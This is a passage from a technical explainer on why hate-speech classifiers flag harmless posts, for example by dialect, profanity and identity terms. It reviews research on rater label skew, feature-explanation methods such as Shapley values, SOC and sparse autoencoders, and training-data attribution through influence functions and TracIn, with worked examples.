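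When raters saw neither the dialect nor the author's likely race, they answered that an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings. The share fell to 33% when they saw the dialect and 30% when they saw the likely race. On a scale where "no" is 0, "maybe" is 0.5 and "yes" is 1, the mean fell from 0.55 to 0.44 in both cases. Scores for whether the raters themselves were offended changed less, falling from 0.33 to 0.25 with information about race and not changing by a statistically significant amount with information about dialect.

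This is good evidence that missing context affects labels, since the posts did not change. But besides naming the dialect, the extra instructions told raters that certain words are harmless in AAE, so part of the drop may come from raters following a new rule. About three-quarters of the raters were white, and some raters may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Sap and colleagues did not train a classifier on the new labels, so the experiment does not show how many false positives better instructions would prevent.

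### How much of the gap is swearing

The classifiers may be reacting to swear words, which are more frequent in the AAE tweets, rather than to the dialect. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) tested this on AAE tweets in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, using newer classifiers trained on the same two crowdworker datasets. They replaced swear words in roughly 6,000 tweets with milder words of similar meaning, such as "butt" for "ass".

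| Label | Original tweets | After substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive (data from Davidson's earlier team) | 96% | 64% |
| Abusive (Founta data) | 68% | 51% |
| Hateful (Founta data) | 28% | 5% |

Grammar seemed to matter little. Tweets with features such as "finna" (about to) or the habitual "be" in "he be working out" got flagged at about the same rate as other AAE tweets. But the comparison included only AAE tweets, so it doesn't show whether the same sentences in standard grammar would have scored lower.

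The size of the swearing effect is uncertain. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the substitution and found an effect in the same direction, but its size depended heavily on the list of replacement words. When Harris and colleagues checked 50 edited tweets, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning, so some of the remaining flags may come from profanity that the method missed. They also did not edit any white-aligned tweets, so their figures do not show how much removing profanity would narrow the gap between the dialects.

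Davidson and colleagues offer a rough way to estimate this. They repeated their comparison using only tweets that contained "b\*tch" or the variant of the n-word that ends in "-a", which many Black speakers use in a friendly way. The classifier trained on data from Davidson's earlier team labeled almost all of these tweets hateful or offensive, whichever group had written them. Across all tweets, that classifier flagged 22% of black-aligned tweets and 8% of white-aligned ones as hateful or offensive, a gap of about 14 percentage points. The n-word variant appeared in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and "b\*tch" in 1.7% and 0.5%, so the two words can account for about 3 of those points.

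Other swear words must explain some of the rest, but probably not all of it. Among tweets with the n-word variant, the classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy data still labeled black-aligned tweets sexist about 1.5 times as often. Sap and colleagues removed the tweets containing each word in turn and recalculated the correlation between AAE and the human labels. Without the n-word variant, the correlation with "hateful" fell from 0.14 to 0.05, but no single word accounted for the correlations with "offensive" and "abusive".

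Even a complete explanation based on profanity would not rule out label skew. If raters mistake a friendly swear word for an attack, the model learns their mistake by associating that word with attacks. Whether a label is correct depends on the rule for applying it. Harris and colleagues understand the "offensive" category as covering any profanity, which would make it correct to flag a friendly greeting that contains a swear word. But Davidson's earlier team had told its crowdworkers to judge the whole tweet in context rather than decide based on particular words. Under that instruction, many of the same labels would be mistakes.

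### When a political community sets the standard

Political groups also differ in what they tolerate. In *Impact of Politically Biased Data on Hate Speech Classification*, Wich, Bauer and Groh (2020) studied this with German tweets. They kept the offensive tweets from an existing dataset and replaced a third, two-thirds or all of the harmless ones with tweets from a left-wing network, a right-wing network or a politically neutral stream. They matched the new tweets' topics to the original data so that differences in topic would not distort the comparison. For each source and replacement rate, they made ten datasets and collected 30 F1 scores.

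Wich and colleagues found that the political skew made the classifiers perform worse. However, no rater had judged the new tweets. The team labelled every tweet that was still online as harmless, assuming that the network it came from did not regard it as hate speech. This imitates a platform that lets each political camp decide what is acceptable, but it provides little evidence of how left-wing or right-wing raters would label the same posts.

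The lower scores also have more than one possible explanation. Wich and colleagues tested each classifier on a held-out part of the same constructed data. If a radical network tolerates abuse, some of its "harmless" test tweets will closely resemble the offensive ones, and the score will fall even if the classifier labels ordinary posts no differently.

### Whose judgements ready-made models match

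A platform that uses a ready-made model cannot examine or replace the original raters, but researchers can still compare the model's outputs with the judgements of different people. *Are you sure?* (Urbinati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for eight hate speech classifiers and three general language models, using two datasets that record each rater's verdict, gender and ethnicity.

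Their measure takes into account how confident the model was. With two possible labels, the penalty for a label is (1 − p)², where p is the probability that the model gave to it. For each verdict they computed:

δ = (1 − p for the rater's label)² − (1 − p for the majority label)²

Suppose the model gives "hateful" a probability of 0.9 and most raters chose that label. The penalty for the majority label is 0.01, and the penalty for "not hateful" is 0.81, so δ is 0.80 for a rater who chose "not hateful". Urbinati and colleagues then measured how much the pattern of negative, zero and positive δ values in each group differed from the pattern among all raters.

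They found no significant correlation between this kind of uncertainty and F1, so a model can predict a group's labels fairly well and still be unsure of them. The evidence is mixed for their conclusion that most models are least certain about content labelled by non-white people. On one dataset, models generally diverged more from non-white raters, but on the other, non-white men had the lowest divergence for 10 of the 11 models. The measure depends on the raters as well as the model, because δ is zero whenever a rater sides with the majority. A group whose members often dissent will therefore stand out whichever model a platform chooses.

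In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai and colleagues studied "ghost predictions", cases in which a model gives a label that no human rater chose. They summarised how confident each model was in these cases and compared this summary with a similar profile of each rater. They then calculated what share of each demographic group was among the quarter of raters closest to the model. A group no closer than average would have about 25% of its members there.

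Men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa were the largest group, with 169 raters, but only about 21% to 22% of them were among the closest quarter, compared with 28% to 29% of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. All four models, from two companies, gave nearly the same result when the team built their profiles from three other datasets. The pattern did not hold when the team built the profiles from the same dataset as the raters, and the figures for the young African men then ranged from 13% to 27% depending on the model.

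Lai and colleagues conclude that recruiting more raters from a group is not enough to make models match it, and they suspect pretraining text is the cause. Their study tests neither claim directly. The team prompted ready-made models and did not train them on these raters' labels, so the size of a group could not affect the models. The four models were also small, with 1 to 8 billion weights, and larger ones might behave differently. The finding still gives platforms a reason not to assume that a model reflects a group just because many of its members took part in an evaluation.

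### How the choice of labels changes the errors

Someone chooses the available labels before anyone rates a post. *Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026) relabelled 2,030 memes from a well-known set that had only two labels, hateful and not hateful. The new labels recorded separately whether the tone was uncivil (rude or dismissive) and whether the content was intolerant (for example, an attack on a group or a call to exclude it). The two often went together, but 13% of the memes were uncivil without being intolerant, and 6% were intolerant in a civil tone.

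They then trained two open models on the old labels and on the new ones:

| Model | Label | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | Hateful | 1% | 75% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | Intolerant | 9% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Hateful | 4% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Intolerant | 9% | 36% |

With the new labels, the models missed far less harmful content and flagged somewhat more harmless content. The gap between the two error rates fell from 0.74 to 0.42 for LLaVA and from 0.54 to 0.28 for Qwen. But different memes are harmful under the old and new labels, so some of the improvement may come from the change in the test. When Herrmann and colleagues tested the retrained models on the old "hateful" label, F1 rose only from 0.67 to 0.71 for LLaVA and from 0.74 to 0.75 for Qwen. Training on both sets of labels together raised the scores to 0.75 for LLaVA and 0.81 for Qwen.

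The new labels also revealed a gap in the old ones. More than 90% of the memes with racist content carried the "hateful" label, but only 35% of those with political intolerance did. The original definition covered attacks based on characteristics such as race, religion and disability, and did not mention political views. A model trained on the old labels may pass a meme that calls for eliminating political opponents, and more careful raters would not correct that error, because it comes from the definition.

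### Whether a correct label exists

Everything so far assumes that a post has a correct label, which raters can get wrong. Some researchers accept this as a working assumption, while others think it misrepresents the task.

Supporters of a single standard argue that a site has to do something with each post, and that users cannot know the rule if a post stays up by some readers' standards and comes down by others'. One label also makes models easy to compare. The meme dataset's builders defended their two-way choice on practical grounds, calling the line between hateful and offensive "murky, and the classification decision less actionable". Under this view, disagreement means that the guidelines need more detail or the raters need more training. Herrmann and colleagues themselves held a session to align their raters' interpretations and had them reconsider the memes on which the two experts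 disagreed.

The opposing view is that such a process can hide a disagreement without resolving it. After the alignment session, the two experts agreed on about 90% of the memes, but the third rater agreed with each of them on only about 70%. The majority decided each label, so the third rater could never change one on which the experts agreed. Binns and colleagues argue that no classifier can be neutral, since someone always chooses whose norms count. Davidson and colleagues reject a single standard for all communities, and the n-word shows why, since it can be a greeting or a racist attack depending on who says it to whom. Supporters of this view want datasets to keep each rater's label, so that researchers can see which groups' judgments a model matches.

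A site that keeps every verdict still has to choose an action. Someone must decide how much weight to give each group, and gender or ethnicity is a crude guide to what an individual thinks. Deferring to a community's norms can also protect abuse. Members of the political networks that Wich and colleagues studied may have tolerated tweets that the people targeted would call hateful.

Separating what a post means from what a site should allow resolves part of this dispute. Whether "I saw his ass yesterday" insults anyone is largely a question of meaning, and people who speak the dialect know the answer. A rater who calls it an insult has made a mistake. Whether a site should allow profanity among friends is a question of values, and there is no correct label until the site makes a rule. An engineer can reasonably blame label skew for the first kind of error. For the second, the engineer has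 to say whose standard the labels should have followed, and it helps to report the error rates under each plausible standard. Binns and colleagues add that the better trade-off between false positives and false negatives depends on why members of an under-represented group leave. False positives matter more if they leave because the site deletes their posts, and false negatives matter more if they leave because of abuse.

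## Feature explanations: what the model relied on

Suppose a moderation model gives the post "I am a gay man" a score of 0.90 on a site that removes posts scoring above 0.80 (both numbers are invented). To trace this false positive to the training data, an engineer must first find out what in the post raised the score. The word "gay" is the obvious candidate, but the cause could also be "man", the two words together or the post's short length.

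A feature explanation identifies which words or concepts affected the model's score. Most methods find them by changing the post, running the model again and comparing the scores.

### Deleting or masking a word

The simplest method, occlusion, removes one word or covers it with a placeholder:

importance of a word = score of the full post − score of the post without the word

If "I am a man" scores 0.20, the importance of "gay" is 0.70. If "I am a gay" scores 0.70, the importance of "man" is 0.20.

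The second of these results is doubtful, because "I am a gay" is odd English, and "gay" as a noun often sounds hostile. The model may be reacting to the odd or hostile phrasing rather than to the loss of "man". Replacing words with placeholders avoids broken sentences, but Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, point out that a classifier's moderation training does not normally include placeholders, so its score for a masked post may mean little.

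Occlusion also fails when the same evidence appears more than once in a post. In "I am a gay man married to another gay man", if a single "gay" is enough to push the score to 0.90, deleting either one leaves the score unchanged, so both get an importance of zero.

### Sharing the score by Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Applied to a post, they measure what each word adds to every possible combination of the other words. For word i in a post of n words:

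φ_i = Σ over sets S of other words: [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S) is the model's score when only those words are present. The factorial factor makes φ_i the average contribution of word i over all possible orders of adding the words to an empty post.

To keep the sum short, treat "I am a" as fixed:

| Words added to "I am a" | Score |
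|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| man | 0.20 |
| gay | 0.70 |
| gay, man | 0.90 |

"Gay" adds 0.60 if it comes first and 0.70 if it comes after "man", so its Shapley value is the average, 0.65. "Man" adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes after "gay", so its value is 0.15. The two values add up to 0.80, the rise from 0.10 to 0.90. The two occlusion scores add up to 0.90 because occlusion counts the extra 0.10 from combining the words twice.

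In the sentence that contains "gay" twice, each occurrence gets half the credit. This split is fair, but it can mislead an engineer by making a word that can trigger a flag on its own look half as important. Similarly, if a post contains "gay", "queer" and "pride", each word may look minor even though their shared subject strongly affects the model's output. An engineer can check for this by deleting the related words together.

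The number of combinations doubles with every word and passes a million at 20 words, so the popular tool SHAP estimates the values from a sample of them. LIME, another common tool, scores many altered copies of a post and fits a simple formula that gives each word a weight. The results of both tools still depend on how the model scores incomplete sentences.

### Swapping one group for another

Replacing "gay" with "straight" in a sentence leaves the grammar intact. If the score drops from 0.90 to 0.15, the model treats the two groups differently. Dixon and colleagues' sentence templates used the same principle. Like their equality difference, a swap misses a problem that affects both groups equally. Some swaps also change the correct label.

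In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) measured how often prompted language models changed their hate label when a sentence's speaker or dialect changed. They took 3,000 sentences from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan and either added a speaker, as in "The Indian person said", or had a language model rewrite the sentence in a dialect. When the speaker's identity was stated, the small model Llama-3-8B flipped 24% of labels for African Americans and 13% for British people. GPT-4-turbo, the most accurate of the four models, flipped about 2% for every group when the speaker's identity was stated and 8% to 11% when the dialect changed.

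These figures overstate the effect of ethnicity. Naming a speaker turns the sentence into a quotation, which could change the label no matter who the speaker is, and the test did not include "A person said" as a comparison. Some dialect versions also changed the sentence's meaning. In "British" dialect, a sentence about wanting to shoot children became a complaint about young people, and the label changed to "not hateful". The models date from 2024, so the exact rates are out of date, but the confounds would affect the same test on any model.

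### Necessary words and sufficient words

A high importance score for a word can mean that removing the word removes the flag, or that the word triggers a flag wherever it appears. Balkır and colleagues measure these two properties, necessity and sufficiency, separately. In "I hate women", the word "women" should be necessary for a hate speech flag, since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. But it should not be sufficient, since most sentences about women are harmless.

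Their definitions use probabilities over posts similar to the one in question:

necessity = P(the flag disappears when the word changes, given a flagged post with the word)

sufficiency = P(a flag appears when the word goes in, given an unflagged post without it)

To estimate whether "gay" is necessary for the flag on "I am a gay man", an engineer would replace the word and see how often the flag goes away. To estimate whether it is sufficient, the engineer would keep "gay" and rewrite the rest, producing sentences such as "The gay couple moved in on Friday". If nearly all of them get flagged, the word is enough by itself to trigger the flag.

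Balkır and colleagues had a language model write the replacements. It changed one or more words at a time and produced about 100 altered versions for each word. They trained this model only on harmless text, because otherwise it might have written hateful sentences around an identity term, and the classifier would have been right to flag them.

The team trained six classifiers, one on "hate" labels and one on broader "abuse" labels from each of three datasets. They measured necessity and sufficiency on openly hateful sentences about women and Muslims from HateCheck, a set of hand-built test sentences. They then tried to use these scores to predict the classifiers' errors on other HateCheck sentences, which is a harder test than checking whether an explanation looks sensible.

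They expected identity terms to be less necessary for abuse than for hate, since abuse does not have to target a group. This held in five of the six comparisons. They also expected high sufficiency to go with false positives on neutral or friendly sentences, such as "We are a group of Muslims":

| Classifier | "Women": sufficiency | Harmless sentences flagged | "Muslims": sufficiency | Harmless sentences flagged |
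|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

The match is close, with a correlation of about 0.95, though the sample is only twelve pairs covering two groups. The same calculation gives about 0.76 for the SHAP scores that Balkır and colleagues published and 0.62 for the LIME scores. For "Muslims", SHAP gave nearly equal scores to the Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers (0.39 and 0.37), although one flagged 78% of the harmless sentences and the other 22%. LIME gave the Davidson hate classifier a score just below zero for "Muslims", although that classifier also flagged 78%. An engineer relying on LIME alone would have ruled out a word that was causing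 most of the false flags.

The last prediction was that a classifier for which identity terms are less necessary would flag abuse aimed at anything. Identity terms were least necessary, on average, for the Founta abuse classifier, which flagged 37% of sentences attacking objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". They were most necessary for the Vidgen hate classifier, which flagged none of these sentences. The classifiers in between fit the prediction less well. HateCheck also labels abuse of individuals as non-hateful, but a classifier trained to find abuse may be right to flag it.

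### Penalising reliance on identity terms

If a word causes false positives, making the model rely on it less should reduce them. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, using classifiers built from BERT, an early language model. Their main training set contained 24,353 posts, 2,027 of them hateful, from Gab, a social network popular with the far right.

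The team first trained a simple word-counting classifier and picked 25 identity terms from its most heavily weighted words, including "muslim", "black" and "homosexual". To measure how much BERT relied on a term, they used a refinement of occlusion called sampling and occlusion (SOC):

φ(p) = average over sampled contexts of [s(x) − s(x without p)]

Here p is the word, x the post and s the model's score for hate minus its score for non-hate. Before masking the word, SOC replaces its neighbours with other plausible words from a language model. Averaging over many such contexts separates the effect of "gay" from the effect of a particular phrase like "gay man". BERT relied heavily on identity terms.

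To see whether this caused false positives, Kennedy and colleagues collected 12,500 New York Times articles containing the 25 terms. They assumed that the articles contained no hate speech outside quotations, so nearly every flag would be an error. BERT flagged 22% of the articles. One flagged passage said that for many Africans "the most threatening kind of ethnic hatred is black against black".

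The researchers then added a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

total loss = ordinary loss + α × Σ over identity terms w in the post of φ(w)²

The larger the setting α, the more it costs the model to rely on an identity term in isolation. The model can still use the term together with its context. As a comparison, the team trained another version with the 25 terms deleted from every post. The results are averages over ten training runs:

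| Version | F1 on Gab posts | Recall on Gab posts | Articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 66.8 | 22.2% |
| Identity terms deleted | 63.4 | 60.1 | 10.2% |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 69.5 | 69.0 | 16.8% |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 66.7 | 69.4 | 9.9% |

Deleting the terms more than halved the false positives on news articles but made the model miss more hate. The strong penalty did as well on the articles without that loss of recall, but it lowered precision on Gab posts from 69.9 to 64.3, so a larger share of the flags there were wrong. The weak penalty's small F1 gain may be chance, as scores varied by a few points between runs. On a second dataset, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, the strong penalty cut the share of news articles flagged from 7.7% to 4.6% and left F1 almost unchanged.

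This is stronger evidence than an importance score, because the team changed the model's reliance on the words and the errors fell. Some of the reliance moved to better signs of hate, as "Muslim" dropped 1,855 places in the importance ranking while "poisoned" and "infection" rose. But "stayed" and "ought" also entered the top 20, which suggests the model partly replaced one set of accidental cues with another.

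### From words to concepts

A model may react to a subject or tone that no single word expresses. A neural network turns each post into a long list of numbers called activations, and researchers can look for concepts in those numbers.

A concept activation vector is a direction in those numbers. To build one for sexual orientation, an engineer collects posts that discuss it and posts that don't, records the activations for both sets, and fits a linear classifier that separates them. The vector v points towards the posts with the concept. The engineer then calculates how fast the score f would change if the activations h of "I am a gay man" moved a little in that direction:

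sensitivity = ∇f(h) · v

A positive value means more of the concept would raise the score. The result depends heavily on the example posts. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), which applies the method to speaking tests, warns that the vector may mix the intended concept with correlated factors. If most of the example posts about sexual orientation came from arguments, the vector would partly represent hostility.

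*Concept-Based Interpretability for Toxicity Detection* (Garg, Singh and colleagues, 2025) applied both concept vectors and a newer method, concept gradients, to a toxicity classifier. Concept gradients replace the straight direction with a second neural network trained to recognise the concepts, which were obscenity, threats, sexual content, insults and identity attacks. For non-toxic comments that the classifier misclassified, concept vectors gave sexual content a score of +0.05 and obscenity +0.02, while concept gradients gave all five concepts negative scores.

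If the classifier flagged a harmless comment, something must have raised the score, and sexual content is a plausible cause. The positive scores may therefore be correct, although Garg and colleagues see them as a flaw in concept vectors. Their formula for the averages uses absolute values, which cannot be negative, so the signs should be interpreted with caution.

In a further experiment, the researchers added 1,000 generated toxic sentences that avoided a list of suspect words, hoping to make the classifier rely less on those words. False positives on 200 test comments rose from 9 to 15. Since they added no harmless sentences, the toxic share of the training set grew from 50% to 60%, which alone could explain the rise.

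### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike concept vectors, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require someone to guess the concept in advance. It is a small additional network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. This helps because a single number in the original activations often responds to several unrelated things.

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, give typical sizes. Their classifier produced 768 activations for each token (a word or part of one). The autoencoder turned these into 6,144 features, of which at most eight could be active for any token. In general:

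z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the original list of activations, z the list of features and ĥ the reconstruction. The function σ sets most features to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to make ĥ as close to h as possible. To find out what a feature means, researchers read the texts that activate it most strongly. For "I am a gay man", they might find one feature that responds to any mention of sexual orientation and another that responds to anti-gay insults. If the insult feature is active, the model has probably mistaken the mention for an insult.

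Kerrigan and colleagues built a tool that ranks features by the errors they accompany. A moderation team could use it to list the features whose posts the model most often flags even though people labelled those posts harmless. The evidence so far is limited, since the researchers tried the tool on news topics with five PhD students. Some participants found features with high error rates but could not tell from the short snippets whether the model or the label was wrong.

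A feature can be active without affecting the score. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) tests for an effect by setting a feature to zero and checking whether the prediction changes. It reports the effect over all texts and over only the texts where the feature is active. The two can differ widely if, for example, a feature is active in 1% of posts and decides the label in half of those. Its average effect over all posts is only 0.5%, which is easy to overlook, but it is 50% for the people who write the posts where the feature is active.

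Several projects apply these features to safety. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a toxicity classifier that uses only features that are more active on toxic text than on clean text, so an engineer can trace every flag to a feature and a token. *NExT-Guard* (2026) uses features to stop harmful chatbot output while the chatbot is writing it. In its examples, the features activated on the risky part of the text, while a purpose-built safety model intervened too early. These few chosen examples do not establish that the feature-based method has a lower false positive rate.

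Researchers' short descriptions of features are often too vague to tell the features apart. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) found that in a set of 722 features labelled by people, 82% shared their description with at least one other feature, and 101 were called "plural nouns". Two features described as "mentions of gay people" could therefore affect a flag in quite different ways.

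### Whether simpler probes do as well

The usual alternative to a sparse autoencoder is a probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. If a probe works equally well, the sparse autoencoder may not be worth the extra work.

*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that autoencoder features beat probes at detecting toxic text, harmful prompts and attempts to get around a chatbot's safety rules. But the features combined information from every token in a text, while the probes used only the last token.

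*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a comparison between autoencoder features and ordinary probes depends on which tokens each method reads. When both read only the last token, the features beat the probes on 2.2% of the datasets. When the features could draw on every token, the figure rose to 19.6% on a sample of 60 datasets. It fell to 8.7% when the probes could also use every token.

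On safety data, whether the plain probe or the autoencoder version does better depends on the model. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained detectors of malicious prompts on 18 datasets, holding out one at a time for testing. The plain probe had the higher AUC on Llama-3.1-8B (0.912 versus 0.838), but the autoencoder version had the higher accuracy on Gemma-3-27B (76% versus 68%).

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to reconcile the findings. It argues that autoencoders are weak at detecting a concept someone has already named, partly because the reconstruction loses information, but strong at discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. On this view, an engineer who already suspects that the word "gay" is triggering false positives should test it with swaps and deletions. An autoencoder is worth trying when false positives cluster and no one can see what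 the posts have in common.

An ordinary probe can offer even this advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues used an autoencoder to find a false shortcut in a dataset of human and AI-written text, where the AI text ended in a full stop more often. They then found that an ordinary probe also reacted most strongly to punctuation. But a probe gives only one overall direction, while an autoencoder can list many separate cues, which helps if a model relies on several at once.

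### Asking the model for its reason

Asking a prompted language model to explain its own flag in plain words is much easier than using any of these methods, but the explanation may not describe what affected the score. For example, its explanation for flagging "I am a gay man" might be that the sentence contains sexual content. The written reasoning of OpenAI's policy-reading model has the same limitation.

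Asking a different model to explain the errors has the same weakness. Garg and colleagues had a language model list the words responsible for their classifier's 232 errors. It listed 786, but they did not test whether deleting those words removed the errors. A stated reason can still suggest an experiment. If the stated reason is sexual content, the engineer can submit "I am a married man" and "I am a straight man" and compare the scores.

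### Why the model learned the feature

Deleting "gay" could lower the score by 0.70 because of skewed selection, skewed labels or pretraining, or even without any skew. Kennedy and colleagues trained their model on a random sample of Gab posts, so the link between "muslim" and hate may have been accurate for that site, but it caused errors when the model classified text from the New York Times.

Fomin's experiment connects features to data, at least at the level of whole datasets. He trained the detector again without each dataset in turn and recorded how much of a feature's weight survived:

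retention of a feature = lowest value, over all datasets, of (weight without that dataset ÷ weight with all datasets)

A value near 1 means that the feature does not depend on any one dataset. A value near zero or negative means that a single dataset supplied most of the feature's apparent link to malicious prompts. Fomin counted features below 0.5 as shortcuts and found 14 among the top 50 on Llama and 22 on Gemma. On Llama, the share of shortcuts rose from 14% to 56% as the cutoff moved from 0.3 to 0.7.

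Removing the 14 shortcut features from the Llama detector changed its AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts caused the detector's poor results on new datasets. Similarly, if a moderation model has learned to flag posts about gay people and an engineer blocks the word "gay", the model may still flag the same posts because of "husband" or "pride".

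## Data attribution: which training examples produced the error

Once a feature explanation has shown that a model reacted to the word "gay", the next step is to find the training examples that caused this reaction. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output. For the flag on "I am a gay man", it would ideally produce a short list of comments for someone to reread, such as friendly comments that raters had mistakenly labelled toxic.

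### Leaving out one example

The most direct way to test a training example is to leave it out, train the model again and see whether the error shrinks. Researchers measure the error by the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. A common version is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If a model scores "I am a gay man" at 0.90 for toxicity, p is 0.10 and the loss is 2.30. If leaving out one training comment lowers the score to 0.85, the loss falls to 1.90. In general:

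effect of leaving out z = L(test post, model trained without z) − L(test post, model trained with z)

It takes far too long to measure every training example's effect by retraining the model without it. Han and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity*, trained a small toxicity classifier on 12,000 posts in about ten minutes. Leaving out each post in turn would have taken about 83 days, and one run per post would not be enough, because chance also affects each result.

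### The influence function

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapts a shortcut from statistics. The engineer works out what would happen if a training example counted slightly more, instead of deleting it.

Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss over n examples, R(θ). If example z gets a small extra weight ε, training looks instead for the weights θ_ε that minimise R(θ) + ε L(z, θ). At a minimum, the gradient (the list of slopes, one for each weight) is zero:

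∇R(θ_ε) + ε ∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0

When ε is tiny, θ_ε is close to θ, so the first term is roughly ∇R(θ) + H(θ_ε − θ). H is the Hessian, a table that records how each slope changes as each weight changes. The original training had already reached a minimum, so ∇R(θ) is zero. What remains gives the shift in the weights:

θ_ε − θ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Multiplying this shift by the slopes of the test post's loss, and dividing by ε, gives the influence function:

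influence of z on the test post = −∇L(test, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The training gradient, on the right, describes how example z pulls on the weights. The inverse Hessian describes how far the weights can move given the other examples. The test gradient converts that movement into a change in the test post's loss. Leaving z out is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so it changes that loss by an estimated −influence ÷ n.

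A positive influence here means the example raised the loss on the test post and so contributed to the error. Some researchers use the opposite sign, and their scores appear below with the sign reversed.

The Hessian requires the most computation. Han and Tsvetkov's classifier has 110 million weights, so its Hessian has about 12 quadrillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by approximating the product of the inverse Hessian and the test gradient once per test post, then multiplying the result by each training gradient. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, their estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining.

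### Two comments containing "gay"

A very small model illustrates the formula. It has a single weight, θ, for the word "gay", and scores a comment as 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−θx)), where x is 1 if the comment contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. It was trained on two comments that contain "gay", one toxic and one harmless. Their effects on the weight cancel out, so training ends with a weight of zero and a score of 0.5 for every comment.

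In this kind of model, the gradient for a comment containing the word "gay" is the score minus the label, with toxic as 1 and harmless as 0. The score is 0.5, so the gradient is −0.5 for the toxic training comment and +0.5 for the harmless one. The test comment is also harmless and contains the word, so its gradient is +0.5. The Hessian is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.25.

influence of the toxic comment = −(0.5) × (1 ÷ 0.25) × (−0.5) = +1

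influence of the harmless comment = −(0.5) × (1 ÷ 0.25) × (0.5) = −1

The toxic comment pushed the model towards the error and the harmless one pushed it away. With n = 2, leaving out the toxic comment should change the test loss by −0.50. In fact the loss falls by 0.69, all the way to zero, because nothing is left to stop training from pushing the weight down. The estimate improves when more comments contain the word:

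| Comments with "gay", half of them toxic | Estimated effect of leaving out one toxic comment | Effect after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.500 | −0.693 |
| 20 | −0.0500 | −0.0513 |
| 200 | −0.00500 | −0.00501 |

The formula is accurate only for small changes. The last row also shows why it may be hard to trace an error to a single example. When the training set contains 100 toxic comments about gay people, leaving one out barely affects the score.

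### Following the training run

A cheaper method drops the Hessian and looks at what happened during training. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, call it TracIn. Each time the model trains on example z, the weights move by −η ∇L(z), where η is the step size. That changes the test post's loss by roughly −η ∇L(test) · ∇L(z). Adding up these changes over the whole run gives the example's total contribution. Few teams record every step, but many save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals, so in practice the sum runs over those:

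TracIn(z, test) = −Σ over checkpoints i of η_i × ∇L(z, θ_i) · ∇L(test, θ_i)

In the example with two comments and a step size of 1, a checkpoint where the word's weight is zero gives +0.25 for the toxic comment and −0.25 for the harmless one. These scores have the same signs as those from the influence function. But they would not change if 200 comments contained the word, because the formula omits the Hessian and so does not account for how strongly other examples constrain the weight.

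Pruthi and colleagues argue that TracIn also measures something more useful than the effect of leaving out a single example. If a training set contains three copies of the same insult, leaving out one changes almost nothing, so each looks unimportant even if the three together caused the error. TracIn credits each copy for the steps in which the model trained on it.

In a test on small photographs, researchers changed 10% of the labels to the model's most plausible wrong answer. They then used TracIn and influence functions to rank the training images by influence on their own loss, since training on a wrongly labelled image tends to shift the model strongly towards that label. To save computation, they applied both methods only to the network's last layer. The top fifth of the TracIn ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions.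 *f-INE* (2025) also reports better results for TracIn than for influence functions on handwritten digits with 20% wrong labels.

TracIn exaggerates the influence of a few odd examples because their gradients are very large, as *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) points out. Its exact version also assumes that the model trains on one example at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic because such training would be far too slow.

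### Datamodels and TRAK

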